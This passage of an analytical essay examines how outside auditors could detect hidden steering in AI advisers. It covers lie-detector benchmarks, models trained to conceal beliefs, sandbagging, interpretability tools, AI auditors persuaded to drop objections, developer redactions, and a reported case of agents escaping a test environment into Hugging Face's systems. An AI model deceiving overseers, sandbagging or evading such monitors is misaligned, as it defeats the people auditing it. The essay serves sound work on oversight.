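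White-box tools can still make a large difference in a single case. For one version with the bias against AI regulation, 1 of 16 runs succeeded with chat alone. That rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that researchers can try to label, and to 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With a black-box tool, 15 of the 16 runs succeeded.

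These rates are generous because the investigator made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model that had none. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a doubt about the whole method, because researchers plant these flaws with narrow extra training. It isn't clear that a tool that helps find planted flaws would also help find behaviour that arose on its own.

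### Which lies the detectors miss

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers from openly available models, to compare detectors across kinds of lie. In some cases the model is instructed to deceive. In others it contradicts an established description of itself, or it claims not to know something or picks a wrong answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues report that two leading families of detector performed close to chance in many of these settings. According to Goyal and colleagues, detectors fail especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. A competent manipulator's transcripts would presumably not reveal its lies either. Goyal and colleagues' own detectors fell from an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds.

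Some of these misses may be due to the labels. Liars' Bench counts as a lie any statement the model believes is false, whether or not the model means to mislead. EleutherAI objects that this includes a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. A detector that didn't flag the last statement would be scored as missing a lie, even though nobody was deceived.

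Cooney and colleagues tried to make the labels more reliable. They trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. One kind believes that the user is a woman. When asked directly, it says it has no idea, but it uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. The researchers compared how well detectors worked on these models and on models that were simply told to lie. They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing scores 0.5.

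| What the detector reads | Balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Balanced accuracy, models trained to lie | Factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds of honesty (told → trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 5.7 → 1.1 |
| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 4.3 → 1.9 |
| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 5.7 → 1.0 |

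The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that each detector misses lies as often as it flags honest answers as lies. For models trained to lie, a clean result from the best of the three detectors would less than double the odds that the model is honest, no matter how trustworthy the auditor is. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from badly placed cut-off points. The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers about three times in four, so a better cut-off might recover some of their accuracy. But an auditor has to choose the cut-off before knowing which models lie.

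A fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is inflated because they removed training examples in which the chain of thought didn't show the hidden belief.

Small technical mistakes can matter as much as these differences between detectors. The design in the table's first row comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that sets the cut-off. With that corrected, the detector caught 73.2 per cent of lies. A clean result would then multiply the odds of honesty by less than 4, instead of the roughly 25 implied by the original rates. Members of an assembly could not have spotted the discrepancy from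 the published figure.

Detectors seem to learn what a particular kind of lie looks like. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise their own lies and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Training on one sort of pretended inability helped with another, such as playing chess badly on purpose, but not with factual lies. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wide range of datasets, and each did worse than guessing on at least one dataset, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

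A lie detector also tests only what a model asserts, so it can't catch a model that steers people by leaving things out. EleutherAI lists omission and distorted reporting among the forms of deception that current benchmarks hardly cover.

### The case for optimism

Lie detection may get easier as models improve. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four worked better on the more capable models, at least when the models were lying on instruction. Hopkins and colleagues found that the large model Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when they just asked it, while small models were near chance.

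Progress can also be quick. In the contest that EleutherAI entered, the organisers' best baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.76 on the public test data. A month later, the leading team reached about 0.97 with access to the models' internals and 0.95 without. EleutherAI suspects that judges did so well without internals because most of the lies concerned facts they could check against their own knowledge. Judges would have no such facts to check if an adviser misrepresented what is worth valuing.

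It may also be possible to remove a fault without detecting it. After training on a single correct answer, every sandbagger in Taylor and colleagues' game performed at its full ability. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got their best results from prompts that encourage honesty and from training on general examples that discourage deception. This is promising for factual honesty, but for moral advice somebody would first have to decide which examples are correct.

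Some new tools turn activations into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one of them, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. One writes a description of an activation *h*, and the other produces a reconstruction, *ĥ*, from the description alone. Both parts are trained to minimize the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², on the idea that a good description should contain what is needed to rebuild the original. If this worked reliably, the public could read an adviser's unspoken thoughts for themselves.

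In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested such tools on auditing tasks, including whether the descriptions reveal that a hint has misled a model or that it has made something up without saying so. Their improved versions did better and made fewer false claims. Training helped on every task at first, but further training made some results worse, so improving the score used in training does not always make the tool more useful to an auditor.

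*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests validity more directly, by checking whether a tool's explanation can be used to pick out the true account of an activation from rival accounts. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations, but only 56 to 64 per cent against fluent accounts of the same activation with one or more claims falsified. An explanation can thus identify the right activation and still be a poor guide to which statements about it are true. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), people who use these tools mostly rely on how well the activation can be rebuilt from the description, even though the inventors warned that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful.

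Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they find plausible, is that detectors add a useful clue to a larger investigation. The strong hope, which they consider far from achievable, is that detectors support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. An assembly that intends to rely on a clean verdict when it makes binding decisions needs the strong hope to be true.

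### When the auditor is an AI

AI systems can carry out far more inspections than people can. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their AI investigator 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in all. A fresh copy of an AI investigator has no memory of earlier runs, so it can repeat a planted-flaw test, which a human team can't do once it knows the answer. With this many repeated runs, researchers can measure how often an auditing method fails, which they can't do from a contest between a few human teams.

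Such a test measures the AI investigator and its tools together. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the investigator never used it. Given summaries from another auditing program, it questioned the model under audit about a third as often as usual and wasted many of its questions on false leads. A good tool can therefore make an AI investigator worse, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

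The trust problem returns when the auditor and the adviser have a similar background. In EleutherAI's trivia experiment, when one of the two models couldn't answer a question, the other couldn't either about 96 per cent of the time, compared with a general failure rate of about 23 per cent. An auditor that has learned the same falsehoods as the adviser will miss the resulting errors. If the same training gave both models the same moral leanings, the auditor might rate slanted advice as balanced. If one company made both, its mistakes or wishes could influence both the adviser and the auditor's verdict.

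Choosing an auditor from a different company helps, but AI systems now take part in so many stages of this research that it is hard to keep the auditor separate from the models being tested. Cooney and colleagues made sure that their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, was not one of the models under test. However, they had also used GPT-5.5 to edit the transcripts used to train those models to lie. Nothing suggests that this distorted their results, but a judge might find it easier to recognise lies edited by a closely related model.

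An AI auditor may also drop an objection when the AI it is auditing argues back. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosures that developers publish with a model. One AI had to justify a decision for which it had some evidence but not quite enough. A second AI audited it and gave a first verdict in private. In most versions, the first AI could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. In 12 per cent of cases, the auditor first objected, then approved the decision without receiving any new evidence, often with caveats. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept polish or confidence as evidence reduced this to 4 per cent. When the first AI couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

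That comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. If auditors wrongly approved 12 per cent of cases even without a reply, a run of 25 cases would contain no wrong approvals about 4 per cent of the time. Even if all 150 cases counted towards each percentage, the reminder's effect would amount to about a dozen verdicts. The post doesn't name the models, and it has no human auditors for comparison. The author also accepts that changing one's mind after an explanation isn't always a failure, since a good explanation can show that an objection was mistaken.

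The experiment also concerned paperwork, not activations, so it doesn't show how often an AI inspecting an adviser's internals would be persuaded to drop an objection. It does show that an AI auditor can notice a problem and then drop it without learning anything new. Probe readings need interpretation too, and it would be dangerous to ask an adviser that can out-argue champion debaters what the readings mean. The author suggests a rule that would suit this case: an objection stands until someone supplies the missing evidence, or until the auditor openly withdraws the objection and gives a reason.

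### What an auditor should state beside a verdict

A tool's accuracy varies with the models it is tested on, so a verdict means little unless auditors also report how the tool was tested and how it performed. They should start by saying which models they tried it on, how the flaws got into those models, and how anyone knows the labels are right. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, so an auditor could more than double the reported figure by testing on the easiest type instead of the hardest.

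Auditors should give the miss rate separately for each kind of flaw, with the number of cases each rate is based on. A tool with a true miss rate of 14 per cent would still find all 20 planted flaws about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 20 flaws doesn't rule out a miss rate that high.

A tool's false-alarm rate has to be measured on harmless models, preferably including some with suspicious habits. Without that rate, a tool that flagged every model would appear to have a flawless record. The rate also affects how likely a flagged model is to be guilty. If 1 adviser in 100 steers its users, and a tool flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, only about 15 per cent of the advisers it flags are steering their users.

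Finally, auditors should list the conditions under which nobody has tested their tools. For an adviser on values, these might include moral questions, conversations that last for weeks, steering people by leaving things out, and the instructions it will receive in use. A capable adviser's internals might also mislead a detector, so auditors should state whether anyone has tested the tool for this.

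A verdict of this kind could still be short. The auditors might report that they found no sign of steering, that their tool flagged 13 of 20 models trained to deceive and 2 of 20 honest ones, and that nobody has tried the tool on moral advice. From those figures, a reader could work out that the verdict multiplies the odds that the adviser is sincere by about 2.6, provided that the auditors are honest and the adviser resembles the models in the test.

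## What auditors may see and what they may publish

An auditor can publish error rates alongside a verdict only if the developer gave enough access to measure them and doesn't block their publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually settle access and publication in one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers also have a good deal of influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

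### Grades of access

With access to outputs only, an auditor can ask an adviser the same moral question in a hundred ways and compare the answers. Slightly deeper access adds the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, which may show that it came close to giving the opposite advice. White-box access adds the activations and weights, so the auditor can train probes, or change the model and observe the effects.

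An auditor may also ask for training data, internal documents and interviews with staff. These could be the quickest way to discover steering that somebody ordered. If a manager told staff to make the adviser favour the company's political interests, a memo may record the order or an engineer may remember it. But if the tendency arose by accident in training, there might be nobody at the company who knows about it, and the auditor would have to find it in the model.

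Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Brundage and colleagues ask for model internals, details of training, records of how the company makes decisions and uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who tests only one component may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

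Time is also a form of access, because an auditor with every permission but only four days will leave most of those permissions unused. Goyal and colleagues mention a classification by Charnock and colleagues that lists the length of an evaluation alongside training data and safety information.

### How much deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues used simulated auditors to measure what auditors gain from deep access, which developers resist. Each simulated auditor was a probe, here a small neural network trained to answer one audit question. The researchers varied how much of the model's internals the probe received, how many queries it could make to the model, and how large it was, as a stand-in for the auditor's computing power. They compared the results on three tasks.

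The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Access to internals reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense, because an auditor who collects enough outputs can calculate the gap from them. Similarly, an assembly could probably find out whether an adviser gives different moral advice to religious and non-religious users with black-box access and enough queries.

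In the second task, the auditor sends an input to a model that answers yes or no, and the developer may cheat by returning the model's response to a different input. The developer chooses a response with the opposite answer and about the same apparent confidence. The probe has to distinguish the honest responses from the swapped ones. The researchers scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

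When the probe received only the yes or no, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was, because a bare "yes" reveals nothing about the input that produced it. Access to the model's internals raised AUROC. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the model's raw score added 0.08. Of its three hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, the last added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even a probe with all this information missed many swaps.

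These models were tiny, each with five numbers as input, so the 0.50 doesn't measure how well anyone could catch a company that tampers with a chatbot's answers. Faked chatbot replies would have to be long and fit the question, but a developer could produce them by having a more scrupulous model answer the auditor. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than one answer, though they add that auditors would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to notice the fakery. An auditor who gets internals from a developer still has to trust the developer, unless the auditor can prove which model they came from.

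The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. Each model was instructed to be truthful or to deceive, and then it said whether simple statements were true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| Internals available to the probe | Conversations to learn from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
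| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with no hidden layer and 3,000 conversations. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With all 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

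This suggests that a developer who is afraid to expose a whole model might let auditors read a single layer, and the auditors would lose little. But how much access they need depends on the model. Probes that used only the text of replies reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the one model where deeper layers kept helping. If a regulator set the required access based on experiments with Gemma, Mistral's auditors would have too little.

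The trade-off looks even worse for unfamiliar lies, where the probes' average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data. When a model chose a wrong answer because the user had announced a harmful purpose, the probes using internals scored 0.49 and 0.47 for two of the models, no better than guessing and slightly worse than with word probabilities. Beyond about 560 training conversations, adding more usually lowered the scores on new kinds of lie. The probes may have learned what a model's activations look like when it has been told to lie, which would not help with an adviser that lies unprompted.

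Some of the published scores overstate how well the probes work. The charts that compare combinations of resources show the best of 64 runs at each setting, chosen on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't choose that way without already knowing the answers. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a better method might achieve more with the same access. They didn't vary access to training data, documents or the weights themselves.

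Auditors need access to an AI adviser's internals to look for a hidden intent. But readers who are told that the auditors had full white-box access can conclude only that the auditors could have caught a familiar kind of steering.

### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict even if one team checked the company's claims and the other accepted them without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. For an AI adviser, these levels would work roughly as follows.

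| Level | What the auditors rely on | What a clean verdict would mean | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the developer tells them, mainly about one system | No sign of steering, if the developer's information was accurate | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the developer's own statements, and a look at the company as a whole | No sign of steering in the model or in how the company handles it, with less taken on trust | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
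| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with little taken on trust | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the developer | No sign of steering, even if the developer had tried to mislead the auditors | No |

An assembly that fears a dishonest developer needs AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. At the available levels, every clean verdict depends on the unstated assumption that the developer told the truth.

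AAL-4 would also protect readers only against deception by the company. An honest developer may have trained an adviser that hides its aims from everyone, and auditors would then depend on the quality of their tools to detect this. Readers would therefore need to know both the assurance level and the tools' error rates, since a good result on one can't make up for a poor result on the other.

The levels also don't specify how long a finding stays valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors publish the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true. For an adviser, those assumptions would include the model version and the instructions it runs with.

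### Why developers hold information back

Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders who can only send queries to a model have already copied some of its abilities, extracted parts of its training data and got around its safeguards. Auditors are also attractive targets for thieves, because one auditor may hold the secrets of several developers. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly reachable systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time.

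Brundage and colleagues suggest two remedies. The developer could show the most secret material to a few members of the auditing team, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The second remedy is risky for an audit of an AI adviser, because the auditors would be relying on one AI's account of the evidence about another and could not check it against the original.

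Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has chosen the first remedy for its embedded evaluators, auditors who work in its offices with nearly the same access as employees. Six METR employees have had company computers and desks there since October 2026. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, meaning how their parts fit together. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic says it generally tries to share even this, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

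Knowing the model's architecture could matter a great deal to an auditor searching for steering, because training a new probe requires knowing which stage of the calculation each activation comes from. Without that knowledge, the auditor would probably have to use the developer's inspection software and trust that it reads the model correctly.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can catch a mistake. According to Clubic, the six can't share their work even with METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic. A member of the public who trusts METR's reputation is therefore trusting only those six people in this case.

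### Who decides what the public reads

In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

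Eighteen researcher-days is little time for an incident of that size, but the ban on queries seems the worse restriction. Records can show what a model did, but an investigator has to run the model under different circumstances to find out whether it would do the same again, or which circumstances mattered. California's law on frontier AI didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because it fell outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI could therefore decide how much outsiders saw.

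OpenAI has since allowed a longer visit. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The public now knows about flaws that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet. The exercise tested the monitoring system, though, not what any model intends.

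A dispute over publication had become public a week before that announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's earlier report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told the agency that this is hard to settle because the facts a company regards as its most valuable property can also show how risky a model is. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and evaluators would disclose redactions and any limits on their access.

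Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluator the next day.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What Anthropic can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Refuse permission to publish |
| Second | More information | Demand redactions, which the evaluators may criticise in public |
| Third | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | Much the same as in the second tier |

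METR is the only organisation in the third tier. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's promise that redactions at METR's level must fall into narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

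The difference between the first tier and the other two is larger than it looks, because a developer with a veto can make honest audits misleading without lying. The illustrative auditor from earlier clears 95 per cent of sincere advisers and 10 per cent of steering ones, so one clean verdict multiplies the odds of sincerity by 9.5. If the developer privately commissions five such audits, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a clean one, the published verdict multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. This is because a steering adviser passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and a sincere adviser almost always does.

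Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. But readers can't rule it out for any developer unless they know about every audit, including those never published. A public list that records each audit before it starts would mostly solve the problem. Readers could then treat a missing report as a warning, though a weak one, because audits also end for ordinary reasons.

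The right to publish also lets readers see how a report changes under review. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that models might automate AI research. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ. It said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and that it would update its review again if the revisions materially affected its opinions. If a reviewer needed permission to publish, these changes could be made in private, and readers might see only the final wording.

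### When the evidence stays secret

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

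METR's audit is the clearest example of what happens when outsiders see a lot but may publish little, though its subject wasn't steering. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews that by agreement left out the most sensitive topics. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data.

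Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. He also said that the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator scheme. Its terms were looser, letting Anthropic redact anything non-public rather than only narrow categories of information, so the assessment doesn't show how the third tier will work in practice.

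McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing a report in full can do harm if it explains how to speed up a dangerous technology. But the company decides which passages are dangerous, and it has a commercial interest in cutting the same passages.

In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended to an important degree on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, mentions METR's table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

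A short statement about what was withheld can change how people should read a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said at the start that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted, so readers could treat the visible evidence as nearly complete. METR (2025) had similarly found that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report on sabotage risk were justified on balance and accurately marked. In November 2026, however, METR told readers that most of the best evidence was missing and that they would have to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

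Readers also can't tell from redaction marks what evidence was never put in a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic report that had no redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on non-public material, such as an internal staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

By Hardwig's standard, a reader may conclude quite a lot from METR's November report. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with data that nobody else outside the company had seen, so they were in a position to know, and the public has good reason to think they were. They also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version "overall understates" the acceleration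 under way at the time, a finding no one could have made from published documents.

This finding is also good evidence of METR's independence, because a compromised auditor would have had little reason to include it. The headline figure is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a doubling in the speed of its research might please investors as well as alarm regulators.

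Readers can't check how METR got from its evidence to its conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine them. Its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the work. Withholding the raw data behind a simple count does little harm, because there are few ways to misread a count. But when a conclusion is a matter of judgement, other specialists might well have reached a different one, and they can't say so without seeing the evidence. A verdict on whether an adviser has a hidden intent would nearly always be a matter of judgement.

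The published evidence may also not be what persuaded the auditors. The public version of METR's report relies on a benchmark index, and thezvi reads METR as implying that this is only the case it was allowed to publish. A flaw in the index is not necessarily a flaw in METR's reasons. But METR can't show publicly that its better evidence survives the criticism, so the public debate can't progress.

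Withholding the inspection tool's error rate would be one of the most damaging redactions in an audit of an AI adviser. Suppose readers know that an honest auditor clears 95 per cent of sincere advisers, but not how often the auditor clears a steering adviser by mistake. If they think 10 and 50 per cent are equally likely, they must use the average, 30 per cent. A clean verdict then multiplies the odds that the adviser is sincere by 3.2. If the auditor could publish the rate and it was 10 per cent, the same verdict would multiply those odds by 9.5.

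Anthropic's argument for secrecy has little force here, because the results of tests on other models, the time and access the auditors had, and the conditions they didn't test reveal almost nothing about how to build an adviser. For example, knowing that an auditor found 13 of 20 planted flaws, wrongly accused 2 of 20 honest models and had four days for the work wouldn't help anyone build a faster AI. A contract could bar the developer from redacting this information. The developer might have better grounds for hiding the training data or the exact design of a probe, since others could use the design to train a model that evades it.

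People other than the auditors could still read the unpublished material. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The board and executives share the company's interest in good news, so the regulators matter most to the public. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that Congress should ask for METR's unredacted report. Legislators would need their own specialists to understand it. If those specialists read the redacted evidence and agreed with METR, the public could also rely on the judgement of people Anthropic had not invited.

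## Who chooses, pays and can punish the auditors

METR's evaluators have desks at Anthropic because the company invited them, and Anthropic could decline to invite them again. METR doesn't take the company's money, however, so it is independent of Anthropic in one way and dependent in another. Independence has at least six parts, and an auditor can have some of them without the rest:

- Selection, meaning who picks the auditor and can replace them. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but each company still decides whether to let it in.
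- Payment. The pollution auditors whom Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied in India held state certificates and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years running, but the plant paid them.
- Other business. A consultancy can charge the same fee whatever its audit finds, and still earn far more by helping clients use the audited company's product.
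- Career ties. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a nonprofit institute that calls for independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) identifies him in its headline by his old job.
- Protection from retaliation. OpenAI can't dismiss METR's staff, but it can dismiss its own employees who talk to them.
- Freedom from the developer's way of seeing things. The UK's AI Security Institute lives on public money, but it ran its sandbagging experiment jointly with Anthropic, so the two may have learned to look for the same signs.

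The last part can be missing even if everyone is honest. If the developer's staff and the auditors all consider a moral outlook neutral, neither group is likely to notice an adviser nudging people towards it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### When the audited company pays

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had refused to approve the accounts. But we can't tell from a single scandal how much the fees mattered, because nobody knows what Andersen would have done without them.

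Duflo and colleagues made that comparison in Gujarat, where a court had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which re-certified audit teams every two years and could decertify anyone who filed false readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost the auditor roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

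With the regulator's help, the researchers took 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four elements:

- The researchers assigned auditors by lot, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
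- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
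| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Factor by which an auditor's "within the limit" multiplies the odds that it is true | about 1.5 | about 7 |

The figures for the changed system follow from the researchers' regression estimates. The last row also assumes that auditors never reported a lawful reading as a violation. On that assumption, auditors passed about 65 per cent of readings over the limit under the usual system and about 14 per cent under the changed system. The regulator therefore learned very little from the reports when factories hired their own auditors, although every auditor was certified.

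In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as lawful under the new rules, so the change didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The chance that an auditor is compromised, which limits how much any clean verdict can be worth, is therefore not fixed by the auditor's character, and whoever designs the system can change it.

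Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did where somebody was ready to act on them. Similarly, an honest report that an AI adviser steers people would achieve little if the developer could go on offering the adviser unchanged.

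The experiment can't show which of the four elements caused its effects, because the researchers introduced them together. Pay may have mattered, since reported pollution in the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' earnings. But something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the elements depend on each other. Auditors on higher pay could still take bribes if nobody re-checked their work, and re-checks would deter them less if factories could keep rehiring lenient auditors.

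### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat scheme relied on a second measurement that was close to the truth. Two teams can sample the same chimney, and if their numbers differ widely, one team has probably made a mistake or lied. Nobody can take a comparable reading of whether an AI adviser means to steer people. If a second auditor ran the same probe on the same activations, the two results would match even if the probe detected only play-acting, and paying auditors to match each other would then reward them for sharing an error.

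The closest substitute for Gujarat's re-checks is to secretly mix test models, some with planted flaws and some harmless, into an auditor's ordinary work and base part of the fee on the results. The payment rule would have to penalise false alarms as well as misses, or auditors could earn more by reporting flaws in every model. Auditors who recognised the test models would also work harder on those than on the rest. Gujarat's auditors couldn't single out the re-checked readings in this way, because they learned of a re-check only after filing their readings, if at all.

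How well random assignment works also depends on how many auditors there are and how similar their skills are. The Gujarat sample had 34 audit firms in its second year, all trained to do roughly the same measurements. If only three organisations could inspect a frontier model's internals, and each had different skills, drawing lots would sometimes pick one without the skills that the inspection needed.

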